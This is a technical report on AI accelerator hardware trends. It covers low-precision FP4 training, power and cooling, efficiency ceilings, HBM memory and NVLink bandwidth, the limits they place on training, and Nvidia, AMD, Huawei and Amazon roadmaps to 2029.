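A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to fetch instructions, decode them and collect the numbers they apply to, rather than to do the arithmetic itself. Dally estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction in an older, 45-nanometre process. That is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a 16-bit multiplication with an addition.

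A tensor core spreads the overhead over many operations. A single instruction multiplies two small matrices, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead. The ratio of total energy to arithmetic energy therefore falls from 21 to about 1.3, a 16-fold improvement. This gain can't be repeated, because removing the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy. The eight-bit version uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic per instruction, so removing its overhead would save 16%.

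Designers can still give tensor cores more of the chip. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock cycle and get about 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves roughly ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need. Much of that excess is control logic and storage that the multipliers can't work without, so designers can reclaim only part of it.

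Research chips also indicate how much efficiency could still improve. Dally describes an experimental Nvidia chip, made on a 5-nanometre process, that reached 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per second per watt. Rubin's dense FP4 peak works out at 19 trillion per watt at its efficient setting. The comparison favours the test chip, which measured only 0.153 mm², ran at a very low voltage, processed inputs that were half zeros and didn't have to fetch data from HBM. Still, it suggests that changes in design and voltage could improve efficiency a few-fold even without a better process. In 2024 Dally expected sparsity, number formats and data movement together to make hardware another ten times more efficient. Rubin has already achieved part of that gain, with about 2.3 times the B200's FP4 performance per watt.

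### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a four-bit multiplier, a sixteenth as many as in a 16-bit one. The wires and storage for the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuits that add up the results hardly shrink at all, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed instead of quadrupling it.

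*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia report, lists the only values that four bits can represent in Nvidia's NVFP4 format as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To make so few values usable, the format divides numbers into blocks of 16 and stores an eight-bit scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, the scale factor is 0.15, so that 0.9 becomes 6. A value of 0.5 becomes 3.33, which the chip rounds to 3 and later reads back as 0.45. A value of 0.03 becomes 0.2, which the chip rounds to zero.

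Such errors matter little when someone runs a finished model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares one of Nvidia's models at 16 bits and in NVFP4 on 13 benchmarks. In NVFP4, the model's score stayed the same on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, fell from 24.4 to 22.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and rose on some other benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of about 0.15 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance on this evidence.

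Training is more demanding because the errors can build up. At each step, training software computes gradients, which are small corrections to the model's weights. If rounding pushes them in a consistent direction, the model drifts. The usual remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.2 to 2 with 80% probability and to 3 with 20% probability, so that the average is right. Gradients also vary greatly in size. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that two studies from before chips supported FP4 had identified bias and range as central constraints on four-bit training.

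In the first large demonstration, reported in 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and a matching model in FP8. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was less than 1% higher with NVFP4 for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was nearly three points worse on coding, which Nvidia suspected was noise in the evaluation.

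Nvidia then trained a much larger model this way. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 20 trillion tokens. To check the effect of FP4, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss. The gap averaged less than 0.4%, smaller than in Nvidia's earlier and smaller models. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the 2025 comparison, because Nvidia did not train a complete 16-bit version, and the copies started from weights that FP4 training had produced. Training also became unstable late in the run, but FP4 was probably not the cause, because switching to 16 bits didn't fix the problem.

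None of these runs used four bits throughout. Nvidia kept the last 15% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's layers and several other parts in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) tested whether better rounding methods make that higher precision unnecessary. With every layer in FP4, a model of 8 billion parameters diverged after 300 billion tokens (its loss climbed instead of falling). With the last 15% of layers at 16 bits, it trained stably to a trillion tokens and finished with a loss just under 1.2% above that of a 16-bit model. A second model, with 30 billion parameters, finished about 0.8% above. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to which method to use in a long run.

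The exceptions reduce the speed gain. Suppose 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest runs in FP4 at four times the speed, as on the GB200. The total time is then 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the original, so the gain is 2.8-fold instead of fourfold. On Rubin, whose FP4 peak is almost nine times its 16-bit peak, the gain would be only about fourfold. Using FP8 for the exceptions would recover most of the difference.

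Researchers disagree about whether FP4 makes sense for the largest training runs. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 375 small training runs:

loss = (a part that shrinks with more parameters and data) + ε_forward + ε_backward + E

The two ε terms are errors from low precision when the model makes predictions (the forward pass) and when it computes gradients (the backward pass), and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The ε terms stay constant as training grows. They are minor in a small run, so faster arithmetic is worth the added error. As runs get larger, the part of the loss that shrinks with training becomes small, and removing the constant errors helps more than the extra speed. If FP4 is 3 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and FP8 is 1.8 times as fast, then under the formula FP8 throughout is the better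 choice once a training run exceeds the equivalent of about 5 × 10²² operations at 16 bits.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is far beyond that point. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so it needed 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴, operations. Even divided by three to account for the speed of FP4, that is over 40 times the threshold. By Kim and colleagues' formula, Nvidia should have used FP8. But the threshold is 250 times the size of Kim and colleagues' largest runs, which used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The small gap in Nvidia's largest model also gives some reason to doubt that the errors stay constant.

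The theory is unsettled as well. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also concluded that the most economical precision rises with the amount of training data. However, *Where, When, and How Many Bits* (2026) analysed a simplified form of training with stochastic rounding and found that low precision need not limit how far the error can fall as the model and the training time grow. FP4 training clearly works at a scale that was untested two years ago, but it is not yet known whether it is the cheapest way to reach a given quality in a frontier run.

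Halving the bits again looks much harder. Two bits allow only four values. With one eight-bit scale factor per 16 numbers, the storage per number would fall from 4.5 bits to 2.5, a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The model would also lose capacity. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) models this as a reduction in the effective number of parameters:

N_effective = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits and γ a constant fitted to experiments. The term in brackets is close to 1 at 16 bits and falls ever faster as P gets small. The paper concludes that going below four bits would force models to become more than four times as large to compensate. Halving the bits saves only about half the cost per operation, so that would be a bad trade. The same paper put the best precision at seven to eight bits, and newer methods have since made four bits workable,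 so its numbers may be too pessimistic. But there is only one halving left before a format of single bits, compared with the three that took Nvidia from FP32 to FP4. It would be unwise to count on another doubling from this source.

### More power per chip

With more power, a chip can run more circuits at once and run them faster. Faster switching needs a higher voltage, and the energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage, so the last gains in speed take a lot of extra power. This is why Rubin performs only slightly better at 2,300 watts than at 1,800.

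Heat is the immediate difficulty. The H100 produces 700 watts, or about 0.9 watts per square millimetre of processor, and Rubin produces 1,800 watts, or about 1.1 per square millimetre, although the memory produces some of that heat. Air can't carry this much heat away from dense racks, so Rubin racks use liquid cooling, and NVIDIA allows the liquid to enter at 45 °C. Liquid this warm can release its heat to outside air in most climates without refrigeration.

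Delivering the electricity is just as hard. Processors run at roughly 0.7 volts, so supplying 1,800 watts takes a current of about 2,500 amperes, and the losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. A large training run also makes thousands of chips start and stop together, causing sudden swings in demand. Nvidia has added energy storage to Rubin's power supplies to absorb these swings, and says this lowers peaks lasting 50 milliseconds by about 20%. It also claims operators can fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget if they run them at efficient settings and manage power across the whole site. On that basis, Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre at 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip when all the site's power is counted.

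Engineers can probably keep raising the power per chip for several generations. A package with ten dies like Rubin's would need about 9,000 watts. But when a site's electricity supply is the limit, the operator can run fewer chips if each one draws more power, so the site's total computing can grow only as fast as the number of operations per joule.

### How far efficiency can go

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling for operations per joule. Their estimate applies to CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit used in practically all processors. They considered four-bit arithmetic and added two costs:

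energy per operation = Q × N_T + C × L × N_W × V²

The first term is the energy for switching transistors. Q is the heat from one switch, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, and a transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much to work reliably. The second term is the energy for charging wires. C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge stored per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N_W is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage.

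The estimate uses a range of values that future chips might plausibly reach for each quantity. The voltage, for example, runs from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and the number of switches per operation from 30 to 3,000. Calculating the result for many random draws from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

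To compare this with the H100, which has no FP4 mode, they assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling at 16 bits is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieved. Applying the same rule to Rubin at 1,800 watts shows how much of the headroom Nvidia has since used:

| Format | Estimated ceiling (trillion operations per joule) | H100 | Rubin | Headroom left |
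|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 2.2 | ×130 |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 2.8 | 9.7 | ×120 |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | none | 19 | ×240 |

Four years of progress reduced the headroom by a factor of 1.6 at 16 bits and 3.4 at eight bits. The headroom is largest at four bits because real chips gain less from short numbers than the square rule predicts. If efficiency at eight bits kept growing by 34% a year, as it did from the A100 to Rubin, it would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 16 years, or in about 11 if the limit were five times lower. The limit is therefore unlikely to constrain any generation now on a roadmap, and the slower pace of new nodes will affect chips much earlier.

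Electricity use matters for the cost of computing in the long run. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. However cheap the hardware becomes, computing will cost at least as much as the electricity it uses.

3D stacking would help real chips approach the limit, but it seems mostly unable to raise it, despite a common claim that stacking and new architectures will do so. Stacking saves energy by shortening the paths between processors and memory, and the estimate already leaves out nearly all of the energy used on those paths. It counts mainly the tiny wires inside the arithmetic circuits, although fetching a single bit from memory takes around 5 picojoules today, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. Much the same holds for computing inside the memory itself, which Ho and colleagues exclude from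 their definition of CMOS.

The reply is stronger for technologies that break the estimate's physical assumptions. Today's transistors lose almost all the energy stored in them each time they switch. Reversible circuits would recover most of it and could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but they would require thoroughly redesigning how chips work. Ho and colleagues also leave out analogue circuits and optical links. Of these, optical links are the closest to market. TSMC planned to start producing a version built into the chip package in 2026, with twice the power efficiency of a separate module on the circuit board. However, this version saves energy on moving data between racks, which the estimate doesn't include.

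## How fast do memory and the links between chips improve?

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To reach its peak 8-bit speed, it has to perform about 590 operations for every byte it reads. When a task needs fewer operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time.

### When a chip has to wait

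Text generation shows most clearly how memory limits speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and an ordinary dense model uses all its weights for each token. If the model has 70 billion eight-bit weights, or 70 GB, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them from memory but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, at two operations per weight. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a single user can't get more than about 48 tokens per second however fast those circuits are.

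Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. With about 295 users, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. But the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation (the key-value cache), and the chip must read each user's separately. On an 80 GB H100, the weights leave only 10 GB for this cache, or 34 MB for each of the 295 users. That is enough only for short conversations, so memory capacity also limits speed.

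Memory speed limits training less because each step processes a large batch of tokens, often millions, and uses every weight many times. In the earlier example of multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 grids, with one byte per number, an H100 takes 0.09 milliseconds to move the 300 million bytes for the two inputs and the result, and 1 millisecond to do the arithmetic.

The difficulty comes from dividing the work. If 1,000 chips share this job, each can multiply one pair of 1,000-by-1,000 blocks. The arithmetic per chip falls 1,000-fold, to one microsecond, but the data fall only 100-fold, to 3 million bytes, which take 0.9 microseconds to move. For blocks of side n:

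operations per byte = 2n³ ÷ 3n² = 2n/3

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the break-even point for an H100 at blocks of about 900 on a side. The same formula gives nearly 1,400 for Rubin, so Rubin is harder to use fully than an H100.

### Memory by generation

| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
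| A100, 80 GB version | HBM2E | 80 | 2.0 | 310 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 | 3.35 | 590 |
| H200 (refresh) | HBM3E | 141 | 4.8 | 410 |
| B200 | HBM3E | 192 | 8.0 | 630 |
| B300 (refresh) | HBM3E | 288 | 8.0 | 630 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 | 910 |

The A100's memory figures come from GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, and Rubin's come from Nvidia. For the B200, the table uses the 192 GB that Nvidia quoted for its GB200 systems, but *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a comparison by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 180 GB.

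In 2023 Epoch AI found that memory had fallen well behind computing speed. Across 47 accelerators, capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, while 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The H100 was the fastest chip in that study by memory bandwidth, which makes it a natural starting point for checking what has happened since:

| | H100 to Rubin | Doubling time |
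|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | ×8.8 | 1.2 years |
| 16-bit peak | ×4.0 | 1.9 years |
| Memory bandwidth | ×5.7 | 1.5 years |
| Memory capacity | ×3.6 | 2.1 years |

From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit computing sped up more than memory did. The number of 8-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth rose by 12% a year, close to the rate of about 14% that Epoch AI's older trends imply. At 16 bits this ratio fell, because peak performance rose only fourfold while memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold. Moving from eight bits to four doesn't change the number of operations per value read from memory, since it doubles both the operations per second and the number of values in each byte.

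This comparison covers only two flagship chips, while Epoch AI's trends cover a much wider range. The result also depends on the dates chosen, because the ratio hardly changed between the H100 and the B200, and nearly all of the increase came with Rubin. Anyone who ran the same test in early 2026 would have concluded that memory was keeping up.

Memory capacity is now improving less than bandwidth. Rubin has no more capacity than the B300, and only about 40% as much per unit of 8-bit speed as the H100. Cost is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Nvidia has reportedly moved its next chip from stacks of twelve memory layers towards stacks of eight (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). With the same memory dies, that would cut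 each stack's capacity by a third.

### How HBM gets faster

The bandwidth of a chip's HBM is a simple product:

bandwidth = number of stacks × data pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specified 2,048 pins per stack for HBM4, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of 2 TB/s per stack. HBM3E has half as many pins, so most of the bandwidth increase from Blackwell to Rubin comes from the wider connection. Rubin's eight stacks need about 9.4 gigabits per second from each pin to reach 19.2 TB/s, which is faster than the standard. AMD's competing MI455X reaches 23.3 TB/s with twelve stacks at only 7.6 gigabits per second per pin, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. AMD can therefore use HBM4 that runs at the standard speed, but it has to buy 50% more stacks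 and fit them in the package.

In June 2026, SK Hynix, one of the three large HBM makers, showed an HBM4E stack with 48 GB of capacity and 4 TB/s of bandwidth (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). Eight of these stacks would supply 32 TB/s, 1.7 times Rubin's bandwidth. Samsung is aiming for twice the performance of HBM4E with HBM5, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests that the number of pins may double again.

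Designers are also changing the base die, the layer of logic at the bottom of each memory stack. In NVHBM, Nvidia moves the memory controller from the main processor to the base die, and it promises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth*, Nvidia currently offers it only to partners who build their own chips to work with Nvidia's links.

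A more radical approach is to generate text without using HBM. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip keeps its data in about 500 megabytes of much faster on-chip memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The 70 GB model above would need about 140 of these chips just to hold its weights.

### Links within the scale-up domain

Nvidia connects the chips in a scale-up domain with its own technology, NVLink. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists its generations:

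| Year | Chip | NVLinks per chip | Total bandwidth per chip (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 4 | 160 |
| 2017 | V100 | 6 | 300 |
| 2020 | A100 | 12 | 600 |
| 2022 | H100 | 18 | 900 |
| 2024 | B200 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 36 | 3,000 |

These totals count both directions, so a Rubin chip can send 1,500 GB/s while it receives 1,500. Over the decade the total grew 19-fold, while 16-bit peak performance grew 190-fold. Since the H100 it has grown 3.3-fold, more slowly than either memory bandwidth or memory capacity. Scale-out network bandwidth per chip grew faster over the same four years, by 4.5-fold, but from a very low base.

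Enlarging the domain has probably helped more than speeding up the links. Until Blackwell, a domain was usually a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joined 72 in a rack, and Rubin's rack has the same number. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared the two domain sizes using nearly identical chips. In each layer, DeepSeek R1 routes each token to 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over many chips means sending tokens back and forth about 120 times for each pass through the model. That traffic travels at 900 GB/s each way within the rack, but at only 50 GB/s between eight-chip servers.

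When each user received 125 tokens per second, the rack produced 4,130 tokens per second per chip, 4.4 times as many as the separate servers' 941. The rack's lead was only 15% at 25 tokens per second per user, and it disappeared at 250. A larger domain therefore helps a lot only within a particular range of speeds.

In March 2025 Nvidia announced two domains, the NVL144 for Rubin and the NVL576 for Rubin Ultra, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported. Both names count processor dies rather than packages. The NVL144 has 72 packages, and Nvidia now sells it as the NVL72. The NVL576 would have doubled that to 144 packages, with four dies each, in a new rack called Kyber whose schedule has since slipped.

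### Copper, midplanes and light

Copper wiring is the main reason a domain ends at the edge of a rack. Electrical signals weaken as they travel along a wire, and faster at higher frequencies. At today's NVLink speeds, a plain copper cable works over only a metre or two, so Nvidia packs the chips and switches close together. One Blackwell NVL72 rack contains about 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of two miles.

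Nvidia first promised 3,600 GB/s per chip for Rubin's links and later lowered the figure to 3,000. According to Hardwareluxx, the signal was not clean enough at the 56 GHz that the original speed required, so Nvidia reduced the frequency to 47 GHz. Speed and frequency both fell by about a sixth, which supports this explanation, although Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

A midplane replaces the thousands of cables with a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. Trays of accelerators plug into one side and trays of switches into the other, which keeps the paths short. Nvidia chose this design for Kyber. A midplane allows more chips in a rack, but the signals still run through copper, so it doesn't let the domain spread over many racks.

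Light in a glass fibre loses very little strength over hundreds of metres. In an ordinary optical link, the electrical signal crosses the circuit board to the edge of the machine, where a plug-in module converts it to light. Co-packaged optics put the converter in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres. Nvidia claims this makes the network five times as power-efficient and ten times as resilient, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a write-up that separates specifications from marketing claims. Those figures are for the scale-out switches that connect racks. Inside a Rubin rack, NVLink still runs over copper.

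Google has used optical links to build much larger domains for years. A pod of its TPU v7 can have 9,216 chips, with copper links inside blocks of 64 and optical links between the blocks. The network is less direct than NVLink, whose switches connect any two chips in the rack. Each TPU connects to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip have to pass through others on the way. The grid suits training methods that mostly pass data between neighbours better than it suits the scattered traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The pod has 128 times as many chips as a rack of 72 GPUs, but how the two compare therefore also depends on the workload.

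UALink is an open standard that AMD and other companies developed as an alternative to NVLink. Its first version, published in 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain. The existing product, AMD's Helios rack, runs UALink over Ethernet hardware and joins only 72 chips, at 3,600 GB/s each. Nvidia originally promised the same speed for Rubin.

### How links limit training

Engineers divide a training run among chips in four ways, each with its own traffic:

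| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model and a share of the batch | gradients for all the weights, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every weight grid | partial results in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | some of the layers | each token's results, where one chip's layers end |
| Expert parallelism | some of the experts | tokens on their way to and from the chosen experts |

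Tensor parallelism produces the most traffic, so engineers try to keep it within the scale-up domain. Pipeline parallelism needs little bandwidth but can leave chips idle while later stages wait for the first results. With P stages and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule wastes a fraction (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. But smaller pieces also mean fewer operations for each weight the chip reads, so memory bandwidth can again limit speed. Better schedules can remove all the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as stages.

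A larger training run that has to finish in the same time needs more chips, so each chip does a smaller share of every multiplication. Bigger batches help only up to a critical size, beyond which extra tokens in a step hardly improve the direction of the weight update. Layers and training steps also have to run in sequence.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how these constraints combine. For H100s in eight-chip servers, they estimated that utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That was about 100 times the largest run at the time, or roughly three years of growth at the prevailing rate of 4.2-fold a year. Past about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run can't finish on schedule however many chips it uses, because the microsecond delays of successive operations alone add up to more than the time available.

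The estimate assumes a dense model, 16-bit arithmetic, three months of training, about 20 tokens of data per weight and chips that never fail. The most important assumption is that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. If batches can grow roughly with the cube root, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own models, the limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic, but the range of five orders of magnitude shows that hardware alone only loosely determines the limit.

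Combining their equations for bandwidth shows what better hardware would do:

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size ÷ layers)² × (network bandwidth² × memory bandwidth ÷ computing speed²)²

All three hardware quantities are totals for one scale-up domain. If computing speed alone doubles, the limit falls 16-fold. This is why the H100's limit was slightly below the 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of the older A100, which was slower but better balanced. Adding chips of the same kind to a domain increases all three quantities in proportion, so the limit rises with the square of the number of chips. Going from 8 chips to 72 would raise the H100's limit 81-fold, to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

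That estimate is too generous because the formula ignores traffic inside the domain and treats delays separately. In the full simulation, H100s connected at NVLink speed across the whole cluster still lost efficiency at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That threshold rose to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP only when every delay was also cut to a tenth. A 72-chip rack probably raises the limit somewhat more than tenfold, after which latency matters more than bandwidth. Rubin's faster memory and scale-out network should help further at 16-bit precision, but less at 8-bit, where its computing speed has grown more.

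### Are memory and links easier to predict than computing speed?

Standards should make memory easier to predict. JEDEC published HBM4 in April 2025, sixteen months before Nvidia shipped complete Rubin racks. Eight stacks at the standard speed supply 16 TB/s, so from then on forecasters could use that figure as a reasonable minimum bandwidth for any eight-stack HBM4 chip.

Nvidia's own figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth changed much more. It announced 13 TB/s in March 2025 and raised that to 20.5 by September and 22 in January 2026. TechRadar found that Nvidia quietly changed its product page to 19.2 in September 2026. The final figure is 48% above the first and 13% below the highest. Rubin's peak 8-bit compute changed far less. Nvidia announced 1,200 quadrillion operations per second for the rack in 2025 and now lists 1,260.

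One likely reason for the difference is that Nvidia designs the processor but depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory. It asked them for speeds well above the standard, partly to stay ahead of AMD. Samsung began shipping HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second in February 2026, so the target was physically possible, but supplying enough memory at that speed was apparently harder. IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* pointed out that a lower requirement lets more of the suppliers' memory qualify for Rubin. Memory bandwidth in Nvidia's eight-chip Rubin server fell further, to about 16 TB/s per chip, which is almost exactly what the standard speed provides.

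Custom base dies may also make memory supply depend on TSMC. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden* relays a Korean report that Nvidia wants the base dies for its custom memory made on TSMC's N3 process, whichever company makes the rest of the stack. A common base die would make it easier for Nvidia to switch between the three memory makers, but all of them would then need capacity at TSMC, and the report casts doubt on whether TSMC can supply enough.

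No public standard sets a minimum for NVLink's bandwidth, which was 17% below what Nvidia originally promised. The number of GPUs in an NVLink domain is even harder to extrapolate. It stayed at eight for most of Nvidia's customers through several generations, then rose to 72 in one step, and the next increase depends on whether Nvidia can build a new kind of rack.

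## What have chipmakers announced for 2027 to 2030?

Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. AMD has announced its MI500 series for 2027, and Amazon has announced Trainium4 for the second half of that year. Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year until 2029. None of these plans includes a chip for 2030.

The table lists the chipmakers' own promises, with the date of the statement each comes from. Speeds are peak figures for one chip package, in trillions of operations per second. A chip is "specified" if its maker has published a speed or a memory capacity, and "named only" if the maker has published only a name, a year and perhaps some of its technologies.

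| Product | Promised date | Promised specification | Firmness | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 at FP4; 288 GB | shipping | November 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1,000 at FP8, 2,000 at FP4; 144 GB | shipping, according to Huawei | September 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2,000 at FP8, 4,000 at FP4; 288 GB | specified | September 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2,000 at FP8, 8,000 at FP4; 192 GB | specified | September 2026 |
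| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 100,000 at FP4 (highest advertised peak); 1 TB | specified | March 2025, March 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | second half of 2027 | 10 times Trainium3 at FP4; twice the memory | specified relative to Trainium3 | December 2026 |
| AMD MI500 series | 2027 | 2-nanometre process; HBM4E | named only | January 2026 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | stacked dies; custom HBM; NVLink 8 | named only | March 2026 |
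| Nvidia Rubin HPC | 2028 | over 50,000 general-purpose cores | named only | November 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 at FP8, 14,000 at FP4; 288 GB | specified | September 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 at FP8, 28,000 at FP4; 384 GB | specified, preliminary | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's chips with Broadcom | second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | 10 gigawatts in total | named only | October 2025 |

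Chipmakers other than Huawei give much less detail about their later chips. Hardwareluxx's *Feynman mit GPU-Stacking, C-HBM4 und Rosa-CPU* gives manufacturing processes and transistor counts for Nvidia's chips up to Rubin, but leaves the process blank for Rubin Ultra and Feynman. Nvidia's supply commitments also fall, from $203 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2027 to $92 billion the year after, according to Tom's Hardware.

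### Rubin Ultra

In June 2024, Nvidia put Rubin Ultra on its roadmap for 2027. At its GTC conference in March 2025, it gave new specifications for the chip and added Feynman for 2028, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*. Nvidia repeated both dates a year later. Rubin Ultra is a refresh of Rubin with four compute dies per package instead of two and 1 TB of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The planned Kyber rack connects 144 of these packages through seventh-generation NVLink.

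Huang said in March 2026 that the Rubin Ultra chip was "taping out" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Rubin was at a similar stage in mid-2025 and shipped in August 2026, so a 2027 release looks feasible for the chip. A 2027 release is more doubtful for the Kyber rack. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed SemiAnalysis's report of a one-year delay. Nvidia denied the report, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026).

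In its 2025 presentation, Nvidia said the 144-package rack would perform 15 quintillion operations per second at FP4 and 5 quintillion at FP8. Dividing by 144 gives per-package figures that can be compared with Rubin's. The FP4 row uses Nvidia's highest advertised peak for both chips because Nvidia has not published a dense FP4 figure for Rubin Ultra comparable to the 35,000 in the table above.

| Per package | Rubin (2026) | Rubin Ultra (2027) | Feynman (2028) | Implied growth per year |
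|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, highest advertised peak (trillion/s) | 50,000 | 100,000 | no figure | ×2.0 to 2027 |
| FP8 (trillion/s) | 17,500 | about 35,000 | no figure | ×2.0 to 2027 |
| FP8 per compute die (trillion/s) | 8,750 | about 8,700 | no figure | ×1.0 to 2027 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 1 TB | no figure | ×3.5 to 2027 |
| Packages in the largest domain | 72 | 144 in one rack | 1,152 | ×4.0 to 2028 |

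All of Rubin Ultra's promised gain in arithmetic performance comes from doubling the silicon in each package, so a buyer with a fixed supply of electricity would get much less than twice the performance. Some reports say Nvidia has dropped the four-die package. If so, performance per package would not double either.

The promised terabyte of memory per package also looks uncertain. SK Hynix's HBM4E stack holds 48 GB, so a terabyte would take at least 21 of them, more than the 20 that would fit on the largest package TSMC plans for 2028. Taller stacks would solve this, but Nvidia has reportedly been moving towards shorter ones to save money. Bank of America estimates that a Kyber rack will have 124.4 TB of HBM4E, according to *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026). That is 864 GB per package, 14% less than Nvidia announced.

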